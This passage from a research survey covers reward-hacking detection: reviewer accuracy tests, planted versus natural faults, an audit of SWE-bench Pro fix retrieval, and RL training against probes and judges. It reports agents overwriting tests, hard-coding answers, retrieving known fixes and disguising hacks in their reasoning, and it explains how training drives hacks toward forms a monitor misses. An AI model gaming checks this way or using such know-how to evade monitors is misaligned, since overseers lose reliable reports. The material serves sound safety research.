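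Further experiments measured AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. Removing the agent's reasoning from the record raised the score of a small reviewer, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. In another experiment, a model first picked out suspicious excerpts and a reviewer then judged only those. Qwen Flash scored 0.958 with its own excerpts and 0.879 with excerpts chosen by the weaker GPT-5 Nano. Anthropic's two-stage review is also limited by its first stage, because the second reviewer reads only the trajectories that the first one flags.

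A reviewer trained to detect hacks can itself overfit. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on all but one of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but AUROC on the School of Reward Hacks dataset fell from 0.869 to 0.729. In a separate experiment, a reviewer trained on free-form responses scored 0.997 on new free-form responses but 0.445 on multiple-choice items, which is worse than guessing.

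### Telling hacks from honest failures

In many of these tests, the honest examples are good-faith attempts at the task. A harder case is an agent that tries, fails, and still gets too high a score. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) introduces a small simulated task to test whether reviewers can tell such failures apart from hacking.

The agent has to reconcile several customer orders with their delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. Suppose one agent reconciles three of six orders and removes the others, while another works on all six but gets three wrong. Both have a visible score of 100%, but each has reconciled only half the orders correctly.

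To label the cases, Kezendirane replays each episode and undoes the suspicious action. With the removed orders back on the list, the first agent's score falls to 50%. The second agent has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 100% and the episode counts as an honest failure.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 episodes, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. Each reviewer worked with two sets of instructions. One listed the two forbidden actions, and the other defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The table gives the results when the reviewers also saw a list of the changes each action made.

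| Reviewer | Instructions | Cheating caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two forbidden actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

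The AUROC figures measure only how well each method separates cheating from honest failures whose scores were too high. Depending on its instructions, Llama either missed most of the cheating or flagged most of the honest failures. Gemini separated the two better and was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 trial episodes to Llama's 2. This supports the idea that a more capable model makes a better reviewer, but with only 14 cases of cheating, the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules did best because they check for the same two actions that define the labels.

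Gemini's AUROC was 0.96 on the broader set of responses that Quan and colleagues used. The tasks differ, but the lower figure here suggests that a reviewer can look better than it is if its test includes few misleading failures.

Kezendirane then tried a form of cheating that neither the instructions nor the rules mentioned, in which the agent adds and completes orders that nobody asked for. If it has finished two of four required orders, adding and finishing two others raises its score from 2/4 to 4/6. Gemini flagged none of the 25 episodes in the main test of this exploit, even with the instructions that defined manipulation by its effect. Most of its explanations correctly described the extra orders, but it treated the episodes as unfinished work and did not identify how the extra orders affected the score.

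Without the list of changes, Llama flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. But every explanation included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. Llama probably reacted to the change in the list and misread an addition as a removal. An alarm like this can still be useful if a person checks it, but its explanation is not reliable. With the list of changes, Llama also flagged 15 of the honest failures.

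All 25 episodes came from one script, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning. A stronger model that recalculated the score without the extra orders might recognise the trick. The records were also short, with at most 30 actions each. Kezendirane cites a study in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

### Kinds of fault the tests leave out

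The four tests mostly cover faults that involve an identifiable action, such as editing a test or reading an answer. This table compares the categories and examples in each test with the six kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | HackBench | TRACE | RH-Detect | Order task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim answer | In part, as test data used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paraphrased answer | No | No | No | No |
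| Structurally encoded answer | No | No | No | No |
| Benchmark-specific shortcut | Yes | In part | In part | No |
| Selection overfitting | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tampering or fetching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the test has no category for the fault, although its broader categories may include a few examples. For instance, a program in TRACE that targets particular test cases might use thresholds instead of stored values. But none of the tests has a reported recall figure for paraphrased or structurally encoded answers.

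These faults may be hard to find in a trajectory because the agent can write them while doing ordinary work. In the refund example, the developer asked the agent to read about a failed case and write a rule, so no single step behind the narrow lamp rule looks suspicious. A reviewer's high recall on deleted files or altered tests is no evidence that it can find such a rule.

Planted hacks may also differ from natural ones in ways that affect recall, a question the next section takes up.

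### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Cursor's audit found that Claude Opus 4.8, running at its highest effort setting, had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's bugs come from real software projects that have since fixed them, so an agent with web access can look up the official repair. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the auditing agent judged all 731 trajectories without knowing which had passed the tests.

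In 57% of the trajectories, the model had found the fix or the corrected file on the public web. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's stored history.

One model was trying to reproduce a reported bug in the program jq, but the installed version was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The model inferred from this that someone had already solved the problem, and it searched for the solution.

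Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access, except for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The second measurement supports the first because it doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement. If the auditor had mistaken harmless web searches for retrieved fixes, blocking internet access should have barely changed the scores. Blocking access also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, which could lower the score of an agent that doesn't cheat. Opus 4.6's score barely changed, which suggests that this effect is small, although newer models may rely more on the web.

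The 63% measures how often the model retrieved a fix, and the 14-point drop is a better estimate of how much this inflated its score. The model solved about 637 of the 731 tasks (87.1%) and retrieved the fix for about 401 of those (63%). If it could not have solved any of those 401 tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It lost only about 103 tasks, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of the 401 without the fix.

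Cursor sells coding tools and promotes its own benchmark, which uses private code, so it has a commercial reason to question public benchmarks and rival models' scores. However, its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison for those models.

The drop supports the auditor's overall finding but doesn't show that the auditor judged individual trajectories accurately. A better check would measure the drop separately for the tasks the auditor flagged and those it did not. If its verdicts are right, nearly all the losses should be among the flagged tasks. Jain reports neither this comparison nor a human check of the verdicts. The rate also depends on the instructions, since models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

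## Whether planted faults predict what a reviewer will miss

Planting hacks, as Li and colleagues did for most of HackBench, lets the tester choose the kind of fault, know exactly where it is and make as many as needed. Software engineers check a program's tests in the same way, using a method called mutation testing. They make many copies of a working program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and run the tests on every copy. If the tests fail on 90 of 100 altered copies, they take this as a sign that the tests would also catch most ordinary bugs.

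A planted-fault test measures a reviewer's coverage only if the reviewer misses natural faults about as often as planted ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of planted hacks but only 70% of natural ones, and it finds 49 hacks in real work. The tester would conclude from the planted-fault result that the reviewer missed one hack, when it actually missed 21.

### Planted and real bugs in the same designs

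*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this assumption on hardware code, which describes digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. Mahmud collected 114 pairs of modules, the units in which this code is written. Both modules in a pair were written for the same specification, but one passes a simulation test and the other fails it. In 97 pairs, a language model produced the faulty module while trying to write a correct one. In the other 17, engineers inserted the fault by hand. Twelve language models reviewed the modules one at a time alongside the specification and judged, without running the code, whether each module was correct.

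For 42 of the designs with a genuine failure, Mahmud also had a planted bug, which was the correct module with one automatic change. Twelve models reviewing 42 designs makes 504 reviews of each kind:

| | Real bugs | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed, out of 504 | 28 (5.6%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

A developer who relied on the planted bugs would expect about 18 misses in 1,000 faulty modules but would get about 56. The rejection rates are nearly equal by design, because both columns use the same correct modules.

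Six of the models caught every planted bug on these designs but missed 11 real ones between them. Real bugs were harder to catch than planted ones for ten of the twelve models, although the numbers for each model are small. Llama 3.3 70B made nine of the 28 misses. All twelve models reviewed the same 42 real bugs, so a few modules with bugs that are easy to overlook could have caused many of the misses.

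Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because they change a single visible token, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The study doesn't test this explanation. The reviewers may also have remembered some of the correct modules, most of which come from a public benchmark, and noticed when one token differed.

The kind of planted bug also matters. Mahmud's full planted set covers 50 designs, or 600 reviews:

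| Change to the correct module | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two results of a conditional | 6 of 120 | 5.0% |
| Reverse the signal level that triggers a reset | 1 of 24 | 4.2% |
| Change a number by one | 1 of 36 | 2.8% |
| Flip a test for equality | 1 of 120 | 0.8% |
| Replace one operator with another | 1 of 168 | 0.6% |
| Swap a logical operator | 0 of 132 | 0% |

The overall miss rate depends partly on which faults the tester plants. If Mahmud had planted only swapped conditionals, the rate would have been close to the 5.6% for real bugs. With only replaced operators, it would have been below 1%.

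### A blind spot caused by wrong labels

Ten of the original 120 modules labeled faulty came from a code generator with extra training, and most of the reviewers missed 30% to 50% of these ten. Mahmud traced this to three modules that were wrongly labeled. The reviewers had correctly judged their logic, which was identical to the correct design, but an explicit delay made their output arrive too late for the test's clock in the simulation. Nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the other seven modules.

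Three more modules had failed because of how the simulation starts. Removing all six pairs halved the total number of misses, from 118 to 59, and lowered the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The effect is so large because the reviewers rarely missed real bugs. If $m$ is the true miss rate, $e$ the share of supposed faults that are actually honest work, and $a$ the share of that honest work that the reviewer approves, then

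$$\text{apparent miss rate} = (1-e)\,m + e\,a.$$

Here $e$ was 5% and $a$ was 82%, so each term contributes about 4 percentage points. As a reviewer improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent misses.

Mahmud looked for these errors after seeing the results, and only among modules that had narrowly failed, so others may remain. Label errors can also make a correct rejection look like a false alarm. All twelve reviewers rejected one module that was labelled correct but turned out not to match its specification.

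Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found similar errors in deliberately written hacks. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Its patches passed the tests on 14 tasks (28.6%). Rajan then compared the patches with the official fixes, first as text and then by running both on the same inputs. On three tasks, the only passing patches were the official fix, apart from a trivial difference in one return statement. Excluding those three left 11 tasks (22.4%).

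These accidental fixes were more common when the attacker could not see the official fix. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 91 passing patches, 28 of which matched the official fix. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often correct. If a reviewer test labels such a patch as a hack, the test will count a correct approval as an error.

Asking another model to check is much less reliable than running the code. Rajan had a model judge whether new tests would block particular hacks. A test blocks a hack if it passes on the official fix and fails on the hack. The judge gave 92 positive verdicts. Rajan could check 61 of them by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. Some of the tests failed even on the official fix. In the runs that discarded such tests beforehand, 16 of 42 verdicts were still wrong because the test passed on both the fix and the hack. In the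 run without that filter, the judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Running the code isn't always enough to label a patch, because two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable. Rajan checked 873 patches from the training data of a public coding agent, and 169 behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but marked another 32 as wrong, and no person labelled any of these patches.

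The test program can also fail. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. With this kind of error, a planted-fault test would record the reviewer as missing a fault that was never in the code.

### Catching faults by rejecting most work

On the 114 pairs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 59 bugs but rejected correct modules 325 times. GPT-4.1 caught 41 of the 42 planted bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules in the main set. Claude Haiku 5.5 caught all 42 and rejected only 2% of the correct modules. The planted-bug results alone would make the two reviewers look almost equally good.

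Reviewers made these rejections because they misapplied the rules of Verilog, objected to legal syntax, or invented requirements that were not in the specification. A reviewer looking for overfitting could make a similar mistake by treating every numerical threshold as a memorised answer.

Reviewers that reject a lot of code also flag some faulty code for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but identified the defect in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset but blamed valid syntax and never mentioned the reset. A tester should therefore count a planted fault as caught only if the reviewer points to it.

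The prompt can affect both kinds of error. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, more elaborate prompts led to more rejections of correct code, but Mahmud reduced false rejections by asking reviewers to trace the logic and give their reasons before the verdict. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 rejected 22 of the 114 correct modules instead of 67, but it missed 10 bugs instead of 2. Gemma 4 31B went from 44 false rejections to 18 without missing any more bugs. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict did not help on average. If a test includes planted faults but no honest work, a developer who picks the prompt that catches the most faults will tend to pick a strict one.

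### From bugs to overfitting

Wrong labels and over-rejection can affect any test of a reviewer. The threefold difference between real and planted bugs is less likely to hold in other tests, because it comes from one kind of code and one way of planting faults. A different set of planted hacks could be harder to find than natural ones.

Overfitting is also harder to label than a bug. A module is buggy if it departs from its specification, which a simulation can usually show. To confirm that the narrow lamp rule in the refund example is overfitted, a tester has to show that it raises the score on known tasks but not on new ones. The general rule for damaged items would be the matching honest case.

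Some kinds of overfitting are also difficult to plant convincingly. It is easy to paste a table of answers into the maze program, and a language model can reword a note about a test maze. Encoding answers in the program's structure is harder, because the tester has to turn them into branches and thresholds that look as if they belong there. One odd wall-count condition in an otherwise clean search would probably stand out, much like Mahmud's one-token changes. Selection overfitting leaves no trace in the finished program, so the tester would have to plant it in the log of attempts.

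Planting faults can also find weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or adding noise, and ran them through the scoring programs. Five of the programs accepted clearly wrong outputs, though models that tried to cheat on these tasks had not exploited any of the five.

### Hacks on request and hacks learned in training

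A tester can also tell an agent to misbehave and keep the record, instead of editing a fault into finished work. An agent that misbehaves on request may do so more openly than one that learned to cheat because cheating raised its reward. METR (2025) ran into this problem with MALT, its collection of agent records. When METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, the model often mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, so METR had another model remove those remarks. METR still describes the prompted examples as often obvious.

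MALT also contains 103 natural examples of reward hacking. METR found them through unusual scores, automatic classification and searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so subtle examples are probably underrepresented. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour at a false positive rate of 5%. We can't tell from these results how much the prompting matters, because the prompted examples involve sandbagging and the natural ones involve reward hacking.

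*Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 exploit trajectories, includes versions that omit the request to hack and the agent's explicit references to hacking but keep the same technical actions. If a reviewer's recall is lower on these versions than on the originals, it was relying partly on the agent's admissions.

Hacks learned in training may lack such admissions. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to exploit coding tests during reinforcement learning, under instructions that ranged from requesting the hacks to forbidding them. Forbidding the hacks delayed and reduced them but did not stop them, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised what the code did. In one example, a model recognised the exploits as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

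Recall can also vary widely among hacks learned in training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested monitors on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, with each monitor's threshold set to give a 2% false positive rate. Without access to the models' reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of the hacks by the open model gpt-oss-20b, but only 61% of those by models with additional character training, which aims to give a model particular values or rules. The paper attributes the difference mostly to which problems each model hacked. The tasks in which a tester plants faults can therefore matter as much as the faults.

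Testers can make planted hacks more realistic. EleutherAI, a research group, trained a copy of a model on exploits and found that the copy's reasoning was more natural to the original model than reasoning from prompted models. A tester could use such a copy to write the planted hacks. Testers can also plant only the opportunity to hack, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does, so that any hack is the agent's own. *SimHack* (2026) records models during training on problems where they can overwrite the tests or hard-code answers to visible examples.

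### How much a perfect score proves

A small test can't rule out a substantial miss rate, even if the reviewer catches everything. A reviewer that misses a fraction $m$ of faults has a probability of $(1-m)^n$ of catching all $n$ in a test. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the reviewer catches all 30 planted faults, the limit is 9.5%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 faults with no misses, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. One miss in 30 raises the limit to 14.9%.

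The formula assumes that the faults are independent examples of one kind. Thirty copies of the same trick in different files provide little more evidence than one. Mahmud's twelve reviewers each caught all 11 bugs made by swapping a logical operator. That is 132 catches in total, but each reviewer saw only 11 different bugs, so any one reviewer's miss rate could still be as high as 23.8%.

Combining different kinds of fault can also make a test look stronger than it is. If a reviewer catches all 30 planted faults of each of six kinds, the combined upper limit on the miss rate is 1.7%, but this applies only to work in which the six kinds are equally common. The limit for each kind alone is 9.5%, or about 15% for 95% confidence in all six limits at once. For a kind that nobody planted, the miss rate could be anything up to 100%.

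The formula also works for false alarms. If a reviewer approves all 30 honest artifacts in a test, its false positive rate could still be 9.5%. Among 1,000 artifacts, 20 of which are hacks, that would mean up to 93 false alarms.

None of these limits allows for a difference between planted and natural faults. The OpenAI model o4-mini caught all 42 planted bugs, which gives a limit of 6.9% on its miss rate, but it missed three of the 42 real bugs in the same designs, or 7.1%.

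### What a coverage report should contain

A useful report would list each kind of fault separately, with the number planted, the number caught and the upper limit on the miss rate. It would mark kinds that nobody planted as untested. For the maze reviewer, one line might read "verbatim answers: 30 planted, 30 caught, miss rate up to 9.5%" and the next "wall-count conditions: untested". It would also state which model did the reviewing, with what prompt, and whether it saw the trajectory and the test items.

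The false positive rate should be measured with the same reviewer, prompt and threshold as recall. The honest cases should resemble the faults, as Mahmud's correct modules do, and there should be enough of them to set a stable threshold. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the threshold for the contest problems came from 187 honest passes, so a 2% false positive rate is about four of them. A few unusual cases could move the threshold and change every recall figure that depends on it.

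Testers should report results for natural faults separately and explain how they found those faults, naming any model that picked them out.

The report should also say who or what confirmed the labels, and how many labels changed as a result. METR estimates that about 490 (6%) of the 8,229 MALT records it presumed benign but did not review have the wrong label. A perfect reviewer tested on these records could appear to have a 6% false positive rate, so METR measured its monitors only on records that people had checked. Quan and colleagues took their labels from the original datasets and caution that a dataset with less reliable labels may look harder than it is.

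## Training a model against its reviewer

A coverage report describes how well a reviewer judges a fixed set of records, but the records change if a developer trains a model on the reviewer's verdicts. Reinforcement learning makes attempts with high rewards more likely. If a flag lowers the reward, the model can still earn a high reward either by solving the task or by hacking in a way that the reviewer misses.

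Suppose a reviewer catches 99 of every 100 hacks before training, and the one it misses is of an unusual type. Only hacks of that type earn the full reward, so training makes them more common. By the end, they may account for most of the hacks, and the reviewer's recall will have fallen sharply even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

### Penalties and screening

Developers usually apply the verdict in one of two ways. A penalty subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the reward $R$ of a flagged attempt:

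$$R' = R - \lambda m,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the reviewer flags the attempt and 0 otherwise. Screening leaves the rewards alone but removes flagged attempts from the training update. GRPO, the algorithm in the experiments below, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. With screening, the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ cover only the unflagged attempts, and the weight of attempt $i$ in the update is

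$$A_i = \begin{cases} (R_i - \mu)/\sigma & \text{if } m_i = 0\\ 0 & \text{if } m_i = 1.\end{cases}$$

A positive weight makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem. Code that runs earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. One attempt is correct, one is a hack that passes, and two are honest but wrong. The table shows how far each reward is from the average, before dividing by $\sigma$, if the reviewer flags the hack.

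| Attempt | No reviewer | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Hack | +1.5 | −0.75 | Removed |
| Wrong (each) | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

The penalty discourages the hack, while screening only stops training from encouraging it. Screening also gives the model less information about what the reviewer flags. If the reviewer misses the hack, both methods reward it as much as the correct solution.

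### A coding environment with a loophole

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* builds on an experiment that the same researchers reported in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from the coding site LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. Because of a flaw in the environment, the model could replace that function by defining its own run_tests() that always passed. The researchers did not tell the model about this flaw or encourage it to cheat. They counted a response as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

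Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps without intervention, it hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

The researchers then compared four monitors, meaning language model reviewers or other automatic detectors. The first used the results of the real tests as ground truth. The second used the same labels with random errors, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time. The third was a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The fourth was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did three training runs with each design.

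| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Almost no hacking | Hacks in 0.9% of responses |
| Ground truth with random errors | Less hacking than with screening, but one run hacked at 90% accuracy | More hacking, but less harm to coding ability |
| Probe | No run hacked | One of three runs hacked |
| Language model judge | Some protection, with harm to coding ability | Two of three runs hacked, with harm to coding ability |

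With the ground truth, both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. Screening still let a few hacks through because the monitor flagged only successful ones. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce this behavior.

The judge caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks but classified only about half of all responses correctly, so it must have flagged a lot of honest work, which probably explains the harm to coding ability. Surprisingly, the probe did better than the random-error monitor with 90% accuracy, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during the penalty runs. The probe's advantage could easily be luck, since there were three runs per design.

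### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

The main study, from November 2026, used ten runs per design and doubled training to 400 steps. It also used a different judge, Qwen3 235B, with a prompt that described reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. Its probe was trained on general examples of dishonest behaviour, such as sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, instead of hacks from this environment. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model's accuracy fell below half its starting level.

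The model still hacked in most of the runs with these monitors. The judge penalty left the model only slightly better at coding than before training, and the probe penalty left it slightly worse.

Low accuracy does not explain this failure. Before training, the judge was right on 86% of a test set and the probe on 76%. Simulated monitors with an accuracy of only 70%, made by flipping some of the true labels at random, did at least as well as the real ones. Random errors give every kind of hack the same chance of getting through, so the model cannot learn to avoid detection. A real judge makes systematic errors, and during training against it the hacks shifted towards forms that it missed.

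A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $s$ be the share of problems the model solves honestly, $q$ the share of hacks the monitor misses and $f$ the share of honest attempts it flags. With the rewards above and a penalty of 3, the average rewards are

$$\text{hacking: } 0.5 + 3q, \qquad \text{honest work: } 0.5 + 3(s-f).$$

Honest work therefore gets a higher average reward than hacking only if $q < s - f$. When hacking increased sharply in these runs, the model could solve about 35% of the problems. With a random-error monitor that is 90% accurate, the average reward was 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. If the model finds a type of hack that the monitor nearly always misses, $q$ for that type is close to 1 and its average reward is almost 3.5, whatever the monitor's accuracy on other hacks.

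Judges with similar accuracy before training also differed in how reliable they remained during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each judged 85% to 86% of the test set correctly. After training against GLM 5.1, the model solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but the study covers only four judges. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

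### How a model can change what a probe reads

A judge reads only the response, but a probe reads activations, the internal numbers that the model being trained computes. A probe can miss a hack because it could never detect hacks of that type, or because training has changed the model's activations for the same text.

The researchers separated the two causes by running the probe twice on each response, once on the trained model's activations and once on the original model's. They call the difference between the two scores "representation drift". A negative value means that training has made the same text look less suspicious to the probe. In the penalty runs, the model first learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start, and its activations drifted later, when hacking was already common.

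A probe trained on hacks from this environment did much better. The researchers collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them, and repeated the runs with the same seeds and the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs hacked, and there was no drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with different seeds, but the average drift in those runs was −0.32, compared with −0.24 for the general probe. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have missed this drift. Rerunning the same seeds is impractical for a large model because it means training twice.

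Screening with a probe produced no drift, presumably because the model no longer learned anything about the probe's scores from flagged attempts. Hacks that the probe had always missed still spread. For judges, screening worked no better than a penalty.

### The recommended design

A monitor has to affect the reward enough to discourage hacking. Small penalties and monitors with low recall did not prevent it. Very large penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing the tests, 40% of the runs deteriorated until the model gave only wrong answers, because it had learned to lower the probe's score instead of solving the task.

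The difficulty of the problems also matters. On the standard set, where the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, every unmonitored run hacked. On an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and the hacking began about 70 steps later. The researchers think that frequent rewards for correct solutions make the model less likely to start hacking.

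They recommend judging monitors by how well they withstand training and how random their errors are, not by accuracy alone. They also favour larger judges, easier problems, and thresholds that catch most hacks but raise more false alarms. When the monitor is a probe, they favour screening and, where possible, training the probe on hacks from the same environment.

To test parts of this advice, they built two more environments. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions, many of which suggest a wrong diagnosis, and half the reward is for agreeing with the patient's mistake. In the other, it writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of facts, so the model learns to invent them. The improved monitors used lower thresholds and easier problems. They also used a stronger judge or, for the probes, screening. The table gives the change in the hacking rate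 compared with no monitor, in percentage points.

| Environment | Basic probe | Improved probe | Basic judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | No reduction | −22.4 | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | No reduction | −9 | No reduction | −86.2 |

The best detection threshold for training can be a bad one for auditing. In medical chat, the improved probe caught 75% of the hacks in a test set but also flagged 48% of the honest responses. An auditor could hardly use such a detector, because so many of its flags would be wrong. It was good enough for screening during training, because a false alarm only discards one of many attempts, and the model's medical accuracy fell by just 1.2 points.

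The improved judge only partly repaired the damage in the biographies. An automatic check could confirm 11% of the facts after training without a monitor, 32% after training with the improved judge, and 49% after training without the extra weight on detail.

All these results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning. The researchers also knew exactly what the loopholes were, which made hacks easy to label. They warn that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the environment.

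### An activation detector and a prompted reviewer

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an activation detector with a language model reviewer. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. In one version it could edit the tests as well as its program, while in the other the tests were read-only. The instructions were to pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only version they explicitly allowed hard-coded answers.

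The detector reads the activations that the agent produces anyway while writing code. It scores each token using two layers of the network, then averages the eight highest scores. The training labels mark any attempted shortcut, even one that fails the tests. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful exploits often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

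The reviewer was also Qwen3-8B, prompted but given no special training. The table gives the AUROC for telling shortcuts from honest work on the same problem.

| Detector | Read-only tests | Editable tests | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reviewer | 0.995 | 0.672 | 35.7 ms |
| Activation detector | 0.997 | 0.981 | 3.2 ms |
| Classifier that compares the original and final tests | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.4 ms |

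With read-only tests, the reviewer did about as well as the activation detector. The shortcuts were hard-coded answers and special cases, both visible in the code. With editable tests, 98% of the shortcuts involved changing the tests, and the reviewer did much worse. Simply comparing the tests before and after detected shortcuts almost perfectly in that setting, so finding these shortcuts does not require access to activations.

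A stronger reviewer would probably have closed much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues took their labels from GPT-5.4, which was given the original tests, final tests and results. A human audit of 305 cases agreed with 97% of the labels. The experiment therefore shows that an activation detector can reproduce a strong reviewer's verdicts quickly and cheaply, but it cannot show that the detector is more accurate than that reviewer.

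They also used the detector's score $\psi$, which runs from 0 to 1, as a penalty during training:

$$R' = R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, the share was between 1% and 5%. Solutions that were both honest and correct on hidden tests rose from between 3% and 6% of attempts to 16% or 17%.

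A smaller penalty did much less. In one series of runs, 81.6% of passing solutions were cheats without a penalty, 81.3% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 29.8% with $\lambda = 1$. At 0.5, a hack detected with complete confidence still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns nothing. At 1, a hack earns slightly more than nothing unless the detector is certain. Longer training with $\lambda = 1$ eventually removed the cheating.

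These results look better than those for probes in the LeetCode experiments, but the detector had two advantages. Jiang and colleagues trained it on hacks by the same model on the same kind of task, an approach that also worked well in the LeetCode experiments. Their agent also had fewer chances to find a weakness in the detector, with at most 2,880 attempts (eight per training step for up to 360 steps), compared with about 102,000 in each LeetCode run.

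### Zero reward for judged hacks in Beam

Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a reviewer in a much larger training run, which produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks. Beam is an open-weight model for coding and other agent tasks. In software and command-line tasks, a judge examines each solution that passes the tests. If it finds reward hacking, the correctness reward drops to zero, but the usual charge for a long response still applies. With $c$ as the correctness reward, the total is

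$$R' = c(1-m) - \text{length cost}.$$

A detected hack thus earns the same reward as an honest failure of the same length. On a task that the model cannot solve honestly, it loses nothing by trying a hack and gets the full reward if the judge misses it, so even a low miss rate leaves some incentive to try. The penalty in *HACKTRACE* is harsher at $\lambda = 10$, where a hack detected with complete confidence earns −9 and an honest failure earns close to 0. A harsher penalty also makes false alarms more harmful, which may be one reason Reflection AI's rule is milder.

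Reflection AI updated the judge's instructions during the run as the model found new hacks. It also tested each patch in a separate environment, so changes to the agent's workspace could not affect the result, and deleted later project history that might contain the official fix. For command-line tasks, another agent tried to pass the tests with wrong or incomplete solutions, and the developers discarded every task on which it succeeded. Reflection AI reports no recall or false positive rate for the judge, so the judge's effect on the model is hard to separate from that of the other measures.

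### Keeping one reviewer out of training

When a model trains against a reviewer, the reviewer may raise fewer flags because the model is hacking less or because it is hacking in ways the reviewer misses. A second reviewer whose verdicts never affect the reward could help distinguish these cases.
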